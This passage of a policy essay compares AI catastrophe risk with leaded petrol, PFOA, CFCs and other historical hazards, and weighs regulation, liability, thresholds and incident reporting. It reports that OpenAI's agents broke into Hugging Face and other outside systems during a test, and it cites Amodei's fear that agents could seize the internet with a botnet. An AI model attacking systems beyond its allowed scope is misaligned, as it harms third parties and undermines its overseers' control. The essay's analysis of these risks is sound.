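Leaded petrol and PFOA mostly harmed people other than those who profited from them, whereas an AI that escaped human control might kill its own makers. This gives even a selfish executive a reason to be careful, but a weaker one than it seems, because he is risking only one life of his own. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at about $13 million, so avoiding a one-percentage-point risk of dying is worth about $130,000 to an average person. A billionaire would no doubt pay far more to avoid that risk, but he may also stand to gain billions by taking it. The same risk to everyone on Earth amounts to 82 million expected deaths, and preventing them would be worth about $1,000 trillion at the American value.

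The executive may also think that stopping would hardly make him safer. He may expect a rival to build the same system a few months later, in which case stopping would remove only the danger his own company adds. People in the older cases also accepted risks to themselves. Thomas Midgley kept promoting leaded petrol after lead had poisoned him, and DuPont kept polluting water that some of its own employees drank.

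Shared danger has sometimes led enemies to agree. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. However, they had come close to war in the Cuban missile crisis less than a year earlier.

Another difference is that some AI developers warn of the danger themselves. DuPont and Exxon knew more than they told the public, whereas AI companies have not hidden the general possibility of catastrophe. A developer's warning is also more credible when acting on it would cost the developer money.

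Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the clearest example. He wrote in his September 2026 essay that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own improvement and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Both of his reasons were things that had already happened, so his case is weaker evidence for the power of forecasts than it first appears.

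A developer's warning also has drawbacks. Critics can dismiss it as advertising, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. A company has to list serious risks in its prospectus, and doing so helps protect it if investors later sue. Managers who speak frankly about the distant future may also still ignore their own staff. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

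AI may be easier to control than fossil fuels because, like CFCs, it has few producers. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and most of them depend on chips made by one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this will help for long. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. The techniques are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They also point out that the American government tried to restrict encryption software but eventually had to drop most of the restrictions.

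Older AI capabilities quickly become cheap. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later a company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3. But training the newest models still takes enormous numbers of chips, so governments could probably slow the most advanced work, although they could not keep a given capability scarce for many years. The comparison with CFCs also fails in one important way. DuPont supported a treaty when it had substitutes to sell, and AI companies have nothing similar.

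### Reasons to expect them to work worse

Governments and companies fear that giving up AI would let an enemy dominate the world, a fear no government had about giving up leaded petrol. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the passage from Amodei that StanislavKrym quotes. A country that slows down alone for longer than that therefore risks losing its lead.

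Narayanan and Kapoor reply that regulation has ended races to cut corners on safety before, in American clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines, by making companies bear the cost of poor safety. They don't expect a similar race between countries, because a country that uses unsafe AI will mostly harm itself. Nuclear power stations, unlike nuclear weapons, never set off an arms race. This is a good argument about accidents in hospitals or factories. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, where rivalry is likely to be strongest, and an AI that spread through the internet would not stay in one country.

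The lack of a substitute is a more basic problem. Cars are the most hopeful comparison, since engineers made them much safer without people having to give them up. Alignment research could do the same for AI if it produced systems that were both capable and reliable. But the collapsible steering column was a known device that worked, and Lifland writes that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can provide some of AI's benefits with much less danger, but they cannot do most of the work that companies want general systems to do.

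Experts also disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the disagreement to last because they think the estimates have no sound basis. An insurer can predict car crashes from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, forecasts may never improve enough for us to learn whether better ones would change decisions.

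They go further and argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The principle is attractive, but it protects only the freedom of those who want to go ahead. People who would bear the risk can reasonably reject the belief that it is small. Expert agreement also did not decide the outcome in the older cases. The Swann committee restricted antibiotics in feed while experts were still arguing, and decades of broad agreement about carbon dioxide have not stopped emissions from rising.

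Events have also weakened one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for calling catastrophic misalignment speculative. They expected a dangerously single-minded system to fail in low-stakes tests long before anyone gave it access to anything important. OpenAI's agents did misbehave in a test, but they attacked another company from within the test. The attack did little damage and led OpenAI to change its practices, so Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of gradual learning still holds in that respect.

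The greatest difference from the past may be that an AI catastrophe would leave no chance to correct the mistake, because humans would be extinct. By contrast, the United States removed lead from petrol after half a century, and children's blood lead then fell.

In the AI Impacts survey of people who prepared early for other dangers, the average score for lack of feedback was 3.8 out of 10, and no case scored above 7. Rick Korzekwa suggested that feedback may be so common that AI developers will get it too, or that AI may be a rare exception. The break-in at Hugging Face favours the first interpretation for now, because developers learned about a dangerous kind of behaviour from an incident that did little harm. That helps only if they can act on what they learned before systems become capable of doing far more harm.

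Governments may have little time to restrict a dangerous kind of AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that within four years AI models went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI developers. New models also reach users quickly. Lazar notes that by 2010 Facebook could take some research from a conference to 700 million users within months. If governments took 13 years to act, as they did with CFCs, the technology would have been replaced long before they did.

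The older record may also make correction look easier than it was. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen pointed out that manufacturers could have developed bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively, and he thought its use would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before scientists knew what to look for. The world had time to correct its mistake with CFCs partly because manufacturers happened to choose chlorine. The record may also be skewed because historians can study only the disasters that humanity survived.

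### A fully convincing argument

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that any sufficiently strong case that AI will cause a catastrophe would probably lead people to prevent it, which almost reverses the first premise. This is a version of the self-defeating prediction that Merton described in 1936. It implies that people who demand conclusive proof before acting are asking for evidence that would make the forecast false.

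Nielsen gives two other reasons why such an argument is hard to produce. First, if people can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence, so they learn little from it about what a superhuman AI might discover. Second, anyone who worked out a detailed route would be wise not to publish it. He contrasts this with the 1939 warning to President Roosevelt, in which Leó Szilárd and Albert Einstein could explain what material might sustain a chain reaction and why German control of uranium mattered.

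The older cases only partly contradict Nielsen. DuPont's managers kept using PFOA despite strong evidence of harm, but they were not in danger of extinction. His claim is most plausible when a disaster would kill everyone and everyone believes that it would. Even then, each country might wait for the others to stop first. A more practical difficulty is that decision-makers will probably have to act before the argument is complete, so a forecast would have to be useful without convincing everyone.

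### What forecasts are good for besides persuasion

A forecast can help lawmakers decide in advance who must prove what in a dispute. In 1937 an untested liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required makers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. That rule later allowed Frances Kelsey to hold back thalidomide, whose worst effect nobody had foreseen. A burden of proof can therefore protect people even when the forecast behind it is vague. But Congress acted only after the deaths, and strict rules can also delay good products.

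Amodei now wants a law requiring risk assessments of new frontier models. In the version Lifland quotes, companies would have to complete an assessment whenever they began training such a model or using it internally, and the government could block either step. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that officials can avoid disputed judgements. Kapoor and Narayanan object to precautionary limits on companies whose tools criminals might misuse, because the companies are not directly responsible for the crime. That objection is much weaker when a company's own AI agents do the damage during a test.

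Forecasts can also support liability and insurance. A company that has read a dated, specific warning will find it harder to argue in court that it could not have known. An insurer can use the same warning to decide what to inspect. In 1866, a year after the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and killed more than a thousand people, a new company in Connecticut began to insure and inspect boilers. Insuring them gave it a financial reason to find faults before they caused an explosion. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to estimate the risk, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

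Liability has limits too. If an AI killed a million people, the loss would be about $13 trillion at the US government's official value of a life. A company worth $2 trillion could pay at most about 15 per cent of that, even if the disaster did not lower its share price. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the cause of a harm may be hard to prove, and that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products.

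Governments can use forecasts to choose which substitutes and defences to pay for. Germany's support for solar power helped make it cheap, but this took more than a decade and depended on a technology that already worked. Private funding can be fragile. DuPont stopped paying for its search for CFC substitutes when the threat of regulation faded.

Defences against AI's harms may be easier to find than substitutes for AI. Bernardi and colleagues divide these defences into measures that prevent a harmful use, block the resulting harm or limit the damage afterwards. If criminals use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords, the company can hide its staff's contact details, train them to recognise such emails, and restrict what any one stolen password can open. Bernardi and colleagues cite a precedent from Britain, where speed limits and safety campaigns helped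 reduce collisions between cars and pedestrians. People can adopt defences against AI without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, but these would offer less protection against an AI able to get around them.

Defences also need money before a disaster. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American governments have invested too little in them, and blame slow, complicated policymaking, which makes it easier for a president to restrict a few companies than for many agencies to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids.

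Forecasts can also be used to agree on thresholds for action before there is pressure to ignore them. The evidence from voluntary promises is discouraging. Robert Kehoe's promise about leaded petrol and DuPont's about CFCs both let the companies decide when the evidence was good enough, and in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. A legal deadline worked better for CFCs because it forced the EPA to reach a decision by 1987. A useful threshold for AI would therefore specify what to measure, what must happen when a model reaches the limit, and which outside body decides whether it has.

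Amodei compares the independent evaluators he wants inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The Federal Reserve's supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Fed's own review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

Finally, a forecast leaves a record that other people can use later. DuPont's internal documents helped its neighbours win compensation, and Exxon's let researchers compare what the company knew with what it said. But managers who fear such lawsuits may stop writing down what worries them. Rules that require companies to report incidents, and that protect staff who report them, can partly counter this.

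LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that European law could still leave incidents like the Hugging Face break-in unreported unless regulators interpret it with its purpose in mind. It also cites a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and a June breach of an Australian government health website, both of which came to light only later. Even a complete record usually helps only after the damage is done. DuPont's neighbours were compensated after the plant had been polluting for decades, and a record would help much less after a disaster that nobody could repair.
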